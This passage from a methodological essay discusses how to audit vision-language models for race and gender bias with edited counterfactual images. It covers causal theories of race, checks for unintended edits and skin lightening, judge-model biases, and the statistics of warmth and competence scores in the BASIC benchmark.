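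Hu and Kohler-Hausmann discuss graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44% of male applicants but only 35% of female applicants got in. The gap vanished within departments, because women more often applied to departments with fewer places per applicant. In the standard causal diagram, the choice of department is an effect of sex that an analyst can hold fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means in that society.

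The fourth step is easier to see in an ordinary hiring experiment. If two CVs list the same high-school diploma, an employer may still assume that the Black applicant went to a worse school, because of segregated schooling. A man and a woman who apply for a job in identical skirts differ in more than sex, because the skirt is conventional for her but not for him.

A counterfactual image set keeps details such as a suit or a stethoscope fixed, but they may not keep their meaning when the face changes. In *How Reasoning Influences Intersectional Biases in Vision Language Models*, Desai, Roy and Chakraborty (2026) asked five open models to guess people's occupations from cropped photographs of faces and to give reasons. Qwen-2.5-VL-3B cited a man's smile as a reason to call him an engineer and a woman's smile as a reason to call her a homemaker. This fits the objection that the same detail can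 be interpreted differently on different faces, but it is one pair of answers from a small model, and Desai and colleagues suspect that the stated reasons are often rationalisations.

Kohler-Hausmann accepts that such experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but thinks they do so because most people agree that applicants with these credentials deserve the same treatment. That is a moral judgement, and it has to come from outside the experiment. Experiments with edited pictures depend on a similar judgement. If a model predicts a lower salary for a Black lawyer than for a White one in the same suit, its defenders can say that it describes an unequal labour market. That defence is much weaker if the model recommends the lower salary, even though the pictures are the same in both cases.

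The objection seems right about what an edit cannot isolate. It matters less for auditing, because Kohler-Hausmann and a conventional auditor could run the same experiment and disagree only about what to call the result.

### What the replies let an auditor claim

Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, focus on what the decision-maker perceives rather than on the traits of the person being judged. An experimenter can change the race that an interviewer perceives, even though nobody can change an applicant's race on the day of the interview. The effect is measured from the moment of perception, so the analyst may treat anything that happened earlier, such as schooling, as background and hold it constant.

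The reply suits vision-language models. The model takes the place of the interviewer, and the auditor can show it the two variants in separate sessions so that the first doesn't affect its response to the second. A human interviewer would remember the applicant from the first meeting, so experiments on people have to compare averages.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) argue in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* that perceiving race may bring other beliefs with it. They cite studies in which names common among Black Americans also changed what people assumed about income and criminal records. They also imagine a society that believes in witches, where a woman moves her lips and waves a stick. Her appearance changes what action onlookers perceive: they see her talking to herself if she wears a flat hat, but casting a spell if she has a pointed hat and warts.

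An auditor then has to decide whether to count such inferences as part of the effect of race. Suppose a model recommends a lower salary for a Black lawyer because it infers a less prestigious law school. If the audit uses only the picture, this inference counts as part of the racial gap. Adding a standard biography to every picture, as Chen and colleagues did for their salary recommendations, removes some of the inference and will probably reduce the measured gap. Both approaches are legitimate, but they measure different things. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's main demand is that researchers state which one they want to measure and why.

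Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, propose breaking race down into elements such as skin colour, name, dialect and neighbourhood. They recommend two designs: exposing people to a racial cue, or comparing members of one group who differ in a single element that an experimenter can change. Both designs are easy to carry out with pictures. For example, an auditor could darken a Latina teacher's skin in five steps without changing her features, and the resulting claim would be about skin tone rather than race as a whole.

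Kohler-Hausmann doubts that an element keeps the same effect when the rest of the bundle changes. Dark skin might affect a model's answer differently when the other features look Indian than when they look Black. An auditor can test this with pictures that combine each skin tone with each set of features. If darker skin shifts the answers by about the same amount with every set of features, the auditor can reasonably treat skin tone as a separate element for that model. Otherwise, the auditor should report each combination separately.

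The philosopher Naftali Weinberger criticises all three positions in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (2023) and offers the account that best fits an edited picture. To test for an effect on an outcome, the experimenter leaves the category alone and sets a signal that normally tracks it to the value it would have had if the category had been different. For example, an experimenter can test whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings by changing a painting's label, without turning a forgery into an original. The test therefore works even if race is a complicated social status with a long history.

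The signal has to be reliable, though. Weinberger's main example is an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), who sent employers similar CVs under stereotypically Black and White names. They first surveyed people about the names and left out those, such as Maurice and Jerome, that are disproportionately common among Black people but that respondents did not perceive as Black.

This condition is hard to meet with pictures, which convey much more than a name does. If a generator also makes every Black woman look younger, the edit partly signals age. An auditor could copy the survey by asking viewers to judge the age, income and mood of the people in the variants as well as their race.

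| Position | What the edit changes | What a gap between variants can show |
|---|---|---|
| Kohler-Hausmann | The signs of a social category, and with them the meaning of other features | Discrimination, if the people shown ought to get the same answer |
| Greiner and Rubin | The race or gender that the model perceives | An effect of that perception on the model's answer |
| Sen and Wasow | One or more elements of race | An effect of those elements, in the combinations tested |
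| Weinberger | A signal that normally tracks race | An effect of race in this setting, if the signal is reliable and conveys nothing else |

### When a fixed feature changes its meaning

Consider a woman's face on a body and suit that first belonged to a man. The suit is conventional for him and slightly unusual for her, like the skirt in Kohler-Hausmann's example. If the model recommends a lower salary for her, the cause may be her gender or the mismatch. Starting from photographs of both men and women helps to separate the two. Imagine that a model recommends these salaries, in thousands of dollars:

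| | Body and clothes from a man's photograph | Body and clothes from a woman's photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Man's face | 100 | 92 |
| Woman's face | 90 | 95 |

An auditor who edits only the man's photograph finds a gender gap of 10. Across both photographs, the men average 96 and the women 92.5, so the gap is 3.5. The other 6.5 comes from the mismatch, which lowers the woman's salary in one photograph and the man's in the other. Chen and colleagues check their pictures for an effect of this kind, but all of BASIC's seed images show men. An auditor could also give the woman a suit cut for women, so that the clothes are equivalent rather than identical. This is defensible, but part of the gap may then come from the new suit.

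Hair raises a similar problem. A face-only edit can leave a Black man with straight fair hair, an unusual combination, but replacing the hair may introduce a style that suggests something besides race. In Desai and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave a man's dreadlocks as a reason to call him a musician. FOCUS leaves the choice of hair to the editor. An auditor could instead make every variant twice, with the old hair and with new hair, and report how much the hair affects the results.

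Headwear needs a stricter rule because it can indicate religion. When Qwen-2.5-VL-3B labelled one man a criminal, its output cited a turban. If an edit adds a turban or hijab to make a new face look more plausible, it changes perceived religion along with race.

Clothing colour can also help viewers recognise someone's job, as a white coat does for a doctor. In red, she may get a less flattering description because the model no longer recognises her as a doctor, and in blue she may look like a surgeon in scrubs. A gap between red and blue is easier to interpret for a DJ or a chess player, who has no customary colour. Before looking at any results, an auditor could sort BASIC's occupations by whether they have a customary colour, then compare the colour gaps in the two groups. The auditor could also ask the model to name each person's job. If it recognises fewer doctors in red than in white,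 at least part of the change in its descriptions may be unrelated to how people feel about red.

The contrast between a shirt and the wearer's skin also depends on skin tone. Suppose a white shirt reflects 80% of the light and a navy one reflects 8%, while a light-skinned person's skin reflects 40% and a dark-skinned person's reflects 10%. The white shirt is twice as bright as the light skin and eight times as bright as the dark skin. The light skin is five times as bright as the navy shirt, but the dark skin is only 1.25 times as bright. Changing the shirt from white to navy therefore increases the contrast for the light-skinned person and almost removes it for the dark-skinned person.

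The same navy garment contrasts differently with light and dark skin. A model that recognises posture better at high contrast could therefore respond to navy clothing differently depending on the wearer's race, even if it has learned no stereotype about navy. An auditor can keep either the garment's colour or its contrast with the skin the same across skin tones, but not both. Testing several shades of each colour would show whether the model's answers depend on hue or contrast.

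### How clothes change the race people see

Clothes can alter which race an edit appears to show. Freeman, Penner and colleagues (2011), in *Looking the Part*, showed people faces ranging gradually from White to Black, with either high-status or low-status attire. People were more likely to categorise a face as Black when the attire was low-status and as White when it was high-status. The effect was stronger for more ambiguous faces. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) cite this result as evidence that people do not perceive race separately from everything else, and it supports that claim well.

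Dressing everyone in a scene in the same clothes doesn't remove the problem, because the clothes will affect how viewers classify ambiguous faces but have little effect on faces that are easy to classify. Freeman and colleagues tested only faces between White and Black, but if the effect extends to other groups, viewers may take a Latino man for White more often when he wears a lawyer's suit than when he wears a janitor's overalls. The gap between Latino and White people would then look smaller among lawyers, partly because fewer viewers saw the edited man as Latino.

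An average success rate over all occupations would hide this, so the auditor needs viewers' labels for each occupation separately. Viewers should label the whole picture, because the audited model's input also includes the clothes. Asking a second group to label only the face would show how much the clothes affect the labels.

### Why BASIC uses red, blue and white

Choi and colleagues chose these colours because people associate them with particular emotions, judgements or stereotypes, citing Wexner (1954), Kaya and Epps (2004) and a review by Elliot and Maier (2013). The first two studied the moods and emotions that people connect with colours, which differs from judging how capable a person in a coloured shirt looks. White was also chosen for its supposed associations, so it is not a neutral baseline.

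Much of the research on colour and judgements of people concerns red and attraction. Lehmann, Elliot and Calin-Jageman (2018), in *Meta-Analysis of the Effect of Red on Perceived Attractiveness*, pooled the available experiments and found only a small average effect, and the evidence from preregistered studies was weaker still. Attractiveness is also different from competence and warmth, which Choi and colleagues measure in the models' descriptions. These studies give a reason to test colour, but they don't predict that people in red should seem more competent than people in blue, as they did to the models in BASIC, so it would go too far to call that result a human stereotype that the models have absorbed.

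It is also unclear whether a colour gap is a social bias. By Kohler-Hausmann's reasoning, a preference for red shirts resembles a dislike of freckles. It is arbitrary and would be undesirable in a system that screens job applicants, but people in blue shirts are not a social group and can change their clothes. Colour matters more for discrimination when viewers associate it with a group. In one of Desai and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B chose "homemaker" for a girl and cited her pink shirt and hat as a reason. Pink is more strongly associated with gender than red, blue or white, so it would be a useful fourth colour for BASIC, on both the men and the women.

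## Checking that nothing else changed

Before trusting a gap between variants, an auditor needs to know whether the edit changed the intended attribute and whether it changed anything else. A check that answers one of these questions can be useless for the other. For example, an editor would pass a check that the chessboard is unchanged if it returned every picture untouched, and it would pass a check that the person is an Indian woman even if it replaced every scene with the same stock photograph of one.

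*Benchmarking Counterfactual Image Generation* (2024) names these properties. Effectiveness is whether the edit produced the intended attribute, minimality is whether the rest of the picture stayed the same, and composition is whether a null edit leaves the picture unchanged. Some researchers add reversibility, which is whether undoing the edit restores the original. *Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a program that always returns the original picture gets perfect scores for composition and reversibility, although it is useless.

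### What each measurement misses

| Measurement | What it tests | Main blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between picture and prompt | The intended attribute, loosely | Any difference from the seed image |
| Race and gender labels from a model | The intended attribute | The model may rely on hair or clothes, and typical faces pass more easily |
| Race and gender labels from viewers | The intended attribute | Some categories are vague, and answers depend on who the viewers are |
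| Pixel difference outside the face | Other changes | Changes inside the face, and small changes that matter |
| Positions of hands and joints | Other changes | Expression, colour and lighting |
| Similarity according to a face recogniser | Whether a clothing edit kept the same face | Lighting and perhaps skin tone, and it doesn't suit race edits |
| Expression or age labels from a model | Other changes | Coarse categories, and accuracy that differs between groups |

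The CLIP threshold of 0.2 that Choi and colleagues used for BASIC tests only whether a picture matches its prompt. A chess player who has turned to face the other way, in a different room, can pass if the prompt still describes the picture. Sirotkin and colleagues' comparison with real photographs tests only realism. Huang, Song and Chen (2026) note in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* that comparing the pixels or encodings of two pictures shows how much changed, but not whether the edit did what the instruction asked.

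Race labels are also inexact. FairFace, a common source of them, records the race that annotators perceived. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes FairFace's Latino and Southeast Asian categories as inherently ambiguous, because people in them often look like people in neighbouring groups. If viewers recognise only 80% of the Latino variants as Latino, some of the edits may have failed, or viewers may disagree just as often about real Latino people. Asking the same viewers to label unedited photographs would distinguish between these explanations.

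### The checks behind FOCUS

Chen and colleagues published more checks than most for FOCUS, their set of 480 face-only edits of 48 photographs.

They first checked where the pictures differed. They used a face-detection program to mark the face, then measured the average difference between pictures from the same photograph, which was 0.141 inside the face and 0.022 outside it. In the median pair, the difference was about eight times as large inside the face as outside. This rules out an editor that redraws whole scenes.

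But a face is usually a small part of a picture. If it fills a tenth of the area, these averages mean that 58% of the total change is outside the face. An average of 0.022 there could be faint noise across the whole background, which probably matters little, or a change of 0.5 in 4.4% of the background, which is enough for a new collar or a different pair of hands. The measure also can't separate a new smile from the intended edit, because both are changes inside the face.

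To check that the edits produced the intended attribute, they asked GPT-4o to label a subset of the pictures. Its labels matched the intended gender every time and the intended race in 97.9% of cases. They don't report the size of the subset. One mistake in 48 pictures would give 97.9%, and the true accuracy could then be as low as 89%. A subset of 48 would also contain only about five pictures for each of the ten groups.

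The same model does much worse on ordinary photographs. In *Exploring Vision Language Models for Facial Attribute Recognition* (2024), GPT-4o matched FairFace's race labels for 76.4% of the pictures when race was divided into six groups and 68% when it was divided into seven. Part of the difference must come from the pictures and categories, since FOCUS has clear portraits and only five groups. But the edited faces may also be more typical of their groups than real faces. A very high score is therefore good evidence that the edits worked, but only weak evidence that the faces represent the people in those groups.

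To check expression, Chen and colleagues had a model label each picture twice as smiling, neutral or serious, using differently worded prompts. They set aside the 5.0% of pictures where the two labels disagreed, then counted a variant as drifted if its label differed from the most common one among the variants of its photograph. They found that 12.1% had drifted, or somewhat more than 50 pictures. At least half the photographs had no drifted variants, so those that did must have had more than two each on average.

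To see whether this mattered, Chen and colleagues removed the drifted variants and repeated a task in which models chose which of two people they would feel more comfortable approaching. The groups kept nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.940, but their win rates moved by an average of 6.9 percentage points. The check therefore supports the ranking more strongly than the size of any small gap. It also does not detect a smile that only became wider. Chen and colleagues do not report drift by group. If drift is equally common in all ten groups, it mostly adds noise, but an overall rate of 12% could also mean that 24% of the women and none of the men drifted, which could bias comparisons between them.

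### A test for mismatched faces and bodies

Chen and colleagues tested whether a mismatch between face and body could explain the gaps. They split the pictures into a matched subset, where the edited gender is the same as that of the person originally photographed, and a swapped subset, where it differs. When models estimated salaries, the gender gap was 0.129 in the full set, 0.112 in the matched subset and 0.148 in the swapped subset. For education, the gaps were 0.104, 0.091 and 0.121. Chen and colleagues conclude that the mismatch is not the main cause of the gaps.

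The matched subset contains no mismatches, so something else must produce its gap. But in this subset men's faces appear only in photographs of men and women's faces only in photographs of women, so the genders again differ in clothes, poses and backgrounds, which the edits were meant to prevent.

The swapped subset is also hard to interpret. Write *g* for the effect of having a man's face rather than a woman's, and *s* for the effect of starting from a man's photograph rather than a woman's. Let *m*₁ be the penalty for a woman's face on a man's body, and *m*₂ the penalty for the reverse. If these effects simply add up,

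$$\text{matched gap} = g + s, \qquad \text{swapped gap} = g - s + (m_1 - m_2)$$

A mismatch penalty that is the same for both genders cancels out, whatever its size. The salary figures would then give *g* = 0.130 and *s* = −0.018, and the larger swapped gap would come entirely from the photographs. Comparing the two subsets can reveal a mismatch penalty only if it is worse for one gender, and even then the comparison can't separate the penalty from *s*.

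A better comparison uses the same pictures but calculates the gender gap separately for photographs that originally showed men and those that showed women, as in the invented salary example earlier. If the penalties are equal, half the difference between the two gaps is the effect of the mismatch.

### Mirroring and cropping

Chen and colleagues also flipped the pictures left to right and asked the model for salary and education again. It gave the same education answer for 91.2% of the pictures and the same salary answer for 81.8%. They describe flipping all 480 pictures, but their confidence intervals fit a test of about 80 pictures. The gaps between groups did not change significantly, but this is weaker evidence that flipping has no effect on them if only 80 pictures were tested.

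Mirroring tests the audited model more than the editor. A flipped picture has the same unwanted smile as the original, so a stable result cannot show that the smile had no effect. Mirroring is still useful for measuring noise, because it has no social meaning but changed almost a fifth of the salary answers.

Cropping is a more direct check, because it removes parts of the background that the editor may have altered. Chen and colleagues used three crops, each the same for all variants of a photograph. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical, to measure how far each group's answers differed from everyone's. Cropping usually changed the divergence by 0.03 or less, which they treat as small. But when they repeated the salary question five times on the whole set, the divergence averaged only 0.017 for race and 0.006 for gender, so a change of 0.03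 is large by comparison. The racial gaps kept their direction after cropping, so the test supports claims about their direction more than claims about their size.

### Editors change some people more than others

All these averages could look good while the editor treated one group worse than the rest. The 5,040 portrait edits by Seo and colleagues are the clearest warning. None of their instructions mentioned skin tone, yet the editors often lightened it, in 44% of the results for White people, 54% for East Asian people and 72–75% for Indian and Black people. The share of results in which the person's apparent race changed also varied by group and editor:

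| Person in the original portrait | Qwen-Image-Edit | Step1X-Edit | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 6.7% | 15.1% | 16.7% |
| East Asian | 5.4% | 1.7% | 9.6% |
| Indian | 8.8% | 14.2% | 18.5% |
| Latino | 14.2% | 11.7% | 15.1% |
| Middle Eastern | 12.1% | 10.0% | 17.9% |
| Southeast Asian | 15.8% | 3.8% | 15.1% |
| White | 1.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% |

White people's apparent race almost never changed. The group with the most changes depends on the editor, so an auditor can't apply one editor's correction to another. Each racial group has only 12 portraits, one for each gender in each of six age bands, so a few unusual portraits could shift these percentages.

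The lightening rates are probably too high. Two vision-language models scored each result from 1 (much darker) to 5 (much lighter), and Seo and colleagues rounded the average up when the scores were one step apart. A split between "no change" and "slightly lighter" therefore counted as lighter, while a split between "slightly darker" and "no change" counted as no change. The prompt also told both models the race of the person in the original portrait, which may have affected their ratings.

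Human raters are therefore an important check, and they reported less lightening than the models did. Thirty people rated 500 of these results, with three people rating each picture. Their ratings still differed between the racial groups pictured by more than chance would explain (*p* < 0.001), and between White people and everyone else (*p* = 0.020). These tests may overstate the certainty because the 500 pictures come from only 84 portraits. Seventeen of the raters were White, eight were Black and one was Asian, so they may have noticed changes more readily in some faces than in others. The unequal treatment seems real, but its size is uncertain.

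Seo and colleagues also measured the effect of adding a description of the person's appearance to the FLUX.2 instruction. A model wrote each description from the original portrait, without naming a race. They report that adding the descriptions lowered the race-change score, which runs from 1 (no change) to 5, by 1.48 points for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for White people.

These reductions are too large to be consistent with the paper's other figures. FLUX.2's average score before the change was 1.62, so the average could fall by at most 0.62, but the reductions for the seven groups average 0.87. They may cover only the portraits in which the person's race had changed. Human ratings of unwanted change also fell, so the description probably did reduce it. But the description also lowered the score for carrying out the requested edit by 0.43 points. An auditor who uses it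 to keep a woman's face the same while changing the colour of her white shirt may therefore get more images in which the shirt stays white.

### Equal success with unequal side effects

The results of a much larger evaluation seem at first to conflict with this. *A Large-scale Evaluation of Text-guided Models for Facial Editing* (Nair, Pandit and Kerner, 2026) tested six editors on about a million pictures made from photographs of celebrities. The instructions, given in sequences of four, asked for new hair, facial hair, hats, glasses or head positions. Most editors followed them about equally well for men and women and for light-skinned and dark-skinned people.

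Nair and colleagues also counted over-edits, which are changes that nobody requested. They used a model to record eight features of every picture, such as hair colour, beard and hat, and counted each unrequested change. The editors made about 25 over-edits per 100 instructions on average, and usually made the most for dark-skinned men. On hair instructions, Google's Nano Banana made 32 per 100 for dark-skinned men and 15 for dark-skinned women, the next most affected group. SeedEdit 3.0 made 33 for dark-skinned men and 17 for light-skinned men, who came next. But when Nano Banana added hats and glasses, dark-skinned women had the most over-edits, at 50 per 100.

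Both sets of results can be true, because an editor can add a convincing beret to everyone and still change one man's beard. The two evaluations also looked for different side effects. Nair and colleagues recorded eight features, which did not include skin tone or expression, so their results neither confirm nor contradict the skin lightening. Their instructions, such as "Add square glasses", also carry fewer social associations than a request to show someone as a chief executive.

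The score for carrying out an edit was meant to account for over-editing. A model rated how well each edit succeeded and how well it avoided unrequested changes, and Nair and colleagues kept the lower rating. But one result with an unrequested change to hair colour still scored 0.8 out of 1. An overall rating like this can look equal across groups even when the side effects differ.

Part of the excess for dark-skinned men may come from how over-edits were counted. Two of the eight features are beards and moustaches, which men more often have to begin with. The recording model's labels also matched those of human annotators in only 79.65% of 2,400 cases, and were particularly unreliable for hair type. Annotators chose neither "straight" nor "curly" in 96 cases, such as buzz cuts, and the model's label matched theirs in only two. If the model labels the same buzz cut curly in one picture and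 straight in the next, this counts as an over-edit even though the hair hasn't changed. Men with very short hair would have more of these false over-edits. The group is also small, with 95 photographs of 16 dark-skinned men, so the pattern needs checking with photographs of other people and with human labels.

### How unequal editing becomes a false gap

Suppose an unintended change appears in a share *u*₁ of one group's variants and *u*₂ of another's, and shifts the audited model's score by *k*. In the simplest case,

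$$\text{measured gap} = \text{effect of the attribute} + k\,(u_1 - u_2)$$

Suppose an editor adds a smile to 20% of the Black variants and 5% of the White ones, and the audited model calls smiling people friendly 30 percentage points more often. The audit will then show a gap of 4.5 points in favour of Black people even if race has no effect on the model's output. If the model also has a real bias of 4.5 points against Black people, the two effects cancel and the audit shows no gap. Adding more images makes the estimate more precise but does not reduce this error.

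If an unintended change is equally common in both groups, it cancels out in this formula. An auditor can therefore tolerate some unintended changes, and should worry more if the rate is 3% in one group and 9% in the other than if it is 12% in both.

The results of Seo and colleagues and of Nair and colleagues concern the group of the person in the original picture, whereas the groups in a counterfactual image set are usually the targets of the edit. The results therefore apply most directly to later edits, such as BASIC's change of clothing colour, where the editor receives a picture of an Indian woman and is supposed to leave her as she is. They are weaker evidence about the race edit itself, but unequal changes are likely there too, because some target groups require more redrawing than others. The auditor should report each check by target group and, where the originals vary, by original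 group too. A null edit on pictures of each group would show how much the editor alters them when no change is requested.

Repeating the edits with a second editor helps, but agreement between editors does not prove that nothing else changed. When Chen and colleagues remade 12 photographs with gpt-5-image, the racial gaps in salary estimates from GPT-5 and Qwen3-VL-Plus kept their direction in only half the comparisons, while the gaps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates kept theirs in all of them. Even full agreement could come from a fault the editors share, as with the three editors that all lightened dark skin.

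### When one model checks the pictures for another

Vision-language models now do much of this checking. GPT-4o labelled FOCUS, which Chen and colleagues then used to test GPT-5 and other models. Gemini 2.5 Flash recorded the features for Nair and colleagues and also scored Nano Banana, the image model from the same family.

Models may score the output of related models too generously. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, analysed 1.29 million scores for picture captions from 12 models. After adjusting for quality, they found that models tended to give higher scores to their own captions and, in some families, to those of related models. Because the study covered captions, a similar bias towards related image editors is only a possibility. In Nair and colleagues' evaluation, Nano Banana also did well on a separate face-recognition measure,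 which suggests that such bias does not explain its good results.

If neither the checking model nor the audited model responds to a slight shift in the background, that shift can't affect the audit. The dangerous changes are those that the audited model responds to but the checking model doesn't detect. Running the checking model again won't reveal them, and another audited model may respond to changes that didn't affect the first.

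Errors that vary by group are worse, because they can hide the imbalance the auditor is looking for. In *From Bias to Balance* (2024), GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising facial expressions ranged from 76.2% to 84.5% across racial groups, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 74.1% to 83.4%. Happy faces were among the easiest to recognise, so a check for smiles should work better than one for sadness or fear. Newer models may do better, but an auditor has to test this for each group.

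The way the auditor poses the question also affects a model's judgement. Huang and colleagues gave five model-based judges 1,196 edited pictures and varied details irrelevant to whether the edit had succeeded. Telling a judge that most other evaluators liked the result raised its ratings. When judges chose the better of two edits, swapping the order reversed up to 60.9% of their decisions, while repeating the question unchanged reversed 1.0–10.5%. An auditor should therefore show each pair in both orders and not tell the model which group a variant is supposed to belong to.

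Huang and colleagues also tested the models they used to verify their pictures. They measured false alarms on unchanged pictures, and sensitivity on pictures where they had deliberately undone or blurred the edit. An auditor could test a checking model in the same way by lightening the skin slightly in 50 pictures from each group, moving a hand in another 50, and mixing them with untouched copies. If the model detects the change in 90% of the lightened White faces but only 60% of the lightened Black ones, its finding that both groups drifted equally is unreliable.

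Many checks don't need a vision-language model. Ordinary software can measure skin colour and hand positions, and these measurements don't depend on how a prompt is worded. People are still the best judges of perceived race, age and expression, provided the raters are varied.

### What an audit should publish

- The rate at which viewers recognised the intended race and gender, for each group, with the number of pictures and the same viewers' results on unedited photographs.
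- The difference from the seed image in the background, clothes and hands, for each group, including the worst cases as well as the average.
- Skin tone, apparent age and expression for each group, with skin tone measured from the pixels.
- The same measurements for null edits of pictures from each group.
- The name, version and prompt of every model used for checking, and how many planted changes it found in each group.
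- The number of pictures removed from each group, and the gap before and after their removal.
- The result with a second editor, on enough seed images to show whether the gap keeps its direction and size.

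## From image pairs to an estimate of bias

An auditor turns matched pictures into a bias estimate by subtraction. The model under audit describes two variants that differ only in gender, the auditor scores both descriptions and subtracts one score from the other, and the average of many such differences is the estimate. Write *Y* for the score, *s* for the scene, *r* for race and *c* for clothing colour:

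$$D_{s,r,c} = Y_{s,r,\text{man},c} - Y_{s,r,\text{woman},c}$$

BASIC has 510 scenes, each with six racial groups and three colours, which gives 9,180 gender differences. Comparing two colours uses 6,120 pairs (510 scenes with 12 people each), and comparing two racial groups uses 3,060.

Subtracting one score from the other removes whatever the scene adds to both, such as the more flattering language used for surgeons than for cleaners. If the two scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, their difference has half the variance it would have for unrelated pictures. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends the same subtraction for comparing two language models on the same questions, and calls the gain in precision "free".

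### How BASIC scores a description

Choi and colleagues tested two sizes each of four openly available models: Llama 3.2, InstructBLIP, Pixtral and Qwen 2.5. Each model described each picture in a new session, and the researchers gave every description three scores. The first is a sentiment score from VADER, a program that rates how positive or negative a text is, mainly from its words. The other two are based on the Stereotype Content Model, a social psychology theory that people judge others by warmth (whether their intentions are good) and competence (whether they can carry them out).

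To score warmth and competence, the researchers used a network that turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They averaged the embeddings of six warmth words, such as "friendly" and "sincere", and of six competence words, such as "capable" and "intelligent". Scaled to length 1, these averages are the two axes, *u*w and *u*c. For a description with embedding *x*, the scores are

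$$\text{warmth} = \frac{a - d\,b}{1-d^2}, \qquad \text{competence} = \frac{b - d\,a}{1-d^2}$$

where *a* = *x* · *u*w is the description's similarity to the warmth words, *b* = *x* · *u*c is its similarity to the competence words, and *d* = *u*w · *u*c is the overlap between the axes. The subtraction corrects for this overlap. A description close to the competence words will also be fairly close to the warmth words, and the formula gives it no warmth credit for that.

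### What the eight models did

Choi and colleagues report their results as t-values, which divide the average difference by its standard error. A t-value can be large because the difference is large or because there are many pairs. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, gives a simple conversion for paired data:

$$d_z = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}$$

*n* is the number of pairs, and *d*z is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The table assumes that the tests used all pairs, as their description implies, but the paper doesn't state the number of pairs. If a tenth of the pairs were missing, the effects would be about 5% larger.

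| Model | Man − woman: sentiment | Competence | Warmth | Blue − red: sentiment | Competence | Warmth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-11B | −0.07 | −0.38 | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.14 | 0.13 |
| Llama-90B | −0.04 | −0.21 | 0.25 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.15 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | −0.09 | −0.37 | 0.28 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | −0.09 | −0.21 | 0.37 | 0.01 | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Pixtral-12B | −0.16 | −0.41 | 0.19 | 0.02 | −0.19 | 0.18 |
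| Pixtral Large | −0.08 | −0.29 | 0.13 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-7B | −0.02 | −0.01 | −0.06 | 0.04 | −0.14 | 0.11 |
| Qwen-72B | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −0.16 | 0.11 |

In six models, women score clearly higher than men on competence and lower on warmth. The Qwen models show little difference on either trait. In all eight models, people in blue score lower on competence and higher on warmth than people in red. Sentiment is slightly higher for women in every model, but clothing colour has no consistent effect on it. People in blue also score lower on competence than people in white in seven models, though the extra editing pass may contribute to that difference.

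Similarly, Asian people score higher on competence and lower on warmth than Middle Eastern people in every model, with competence effects from 0.06 to 0.29. The pictures of Asian people had also been edited less often.

These effects are smaller than the t-values suggest. Llama-11B's t of −35.93 for gender and competence corresponds to an effect size of −0.38. If the differences follow a bell curve, the woman scores higher in about 65% of pairs. On the same assumption, its t of −11.08 for blue against white corresponds to an effect size of −0.14, with white scoring higher in 56% of pairs. Pixtral Large's t of 2.05 for sentiment in blue and red is also statistically significant, but the effect size is 0.03, and blue scores higher in only 51% of pairs.

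By the usual convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, but Lakens warns that these benchmarks are arbitrary and that small effects can have large consequences. They also fit *d*z badly, because *d*z depends on how well the pictures match. *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* (2019) gives an example in which ten people recognise words 17 milliseconds faster after a related word. The differences have a standard deviation of 17.7, so *d*z is 0.96. The reaction times have standard deviations of 52 and 57, so the ordinary effect size is only about 0.31. An auditor should therefore also publish the average scores and their standard deviations. Otherwise, a benchmark may seem to reveal more bias because its pictures are better matched.

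### How the two scores trade off

The gender result is surprising because it reverses a familiar stereotype. Fraser, Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2021), in *Understanding and Countering Stereotypes*, summarise surveys in which people saw men as competent but cold, and mothers as warm but less competent. The models may differ from people, but the scoring formula alone can also produce opposite changes.

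Suppose the axes overlap by *d* = 0.7 and a description has a similarity of 0.30 to both sets of words. Both scores are then 0.09 / 0.51 = 0.176. If the model adds a remark about skill that raises only the competence similarity, to 0.32, the competence score rises to 0.216 and the warmth score falls to 0.149, even though the description is no less friendly.

A description's warmth score can fall even when the description moves closer to the warmth words. If the competence similarity rises by 0.03 and the warmth similarity by 0.01, the warmth score falls by about 0.02. This happens because the score measures warmth beyond what the description's competence would predict, much as a regression measures the effect of one variable with another held fixed. A lower score of this kind therefore doesn't mean that the model described someone less warmly.

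How much of BASIC's mirrored pattern comes from this depends on *d*, which Choi and colleagues do not report. Running the formula backwards gives a rough idea:

$$\text{change in } a = \text{change in warmth} + d \times \text{change in competence}$$

The same holds for *b* with the two scores exchanged. If *d* is 0.7 and the differences in both scores have the same standard deviation, Llama-11B's warmth gap of 0.30 between men and women corresponds to a gap of only 0.04 in similarity to the warmth words. In Pixtral-12B the direction reverses, and the women's descriptions are closer to the warmth words by 0.10. In InstructBLIP-13B the men's descriptions are still closer, by 0.22. For blue against red, the effects on both dimensions shrink by roughly half or more in nearly every model.

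With an overlap of 0.3, Llama-11B would keep a warmth gap of 0.19, so the conclusion depends on the size of the overlap, which anyone with the same embedding network could calculate in minutes. The scores also don't always move in opposite directions. Pixtral-12B's descriptions of people in red score lower on both dimensions than its descriptions of people in white. The overlap could therefore explain much of the mirroring but probably not all the differences. Publishing *a* and *b* alongside the adjusted scores would show how much it explains.

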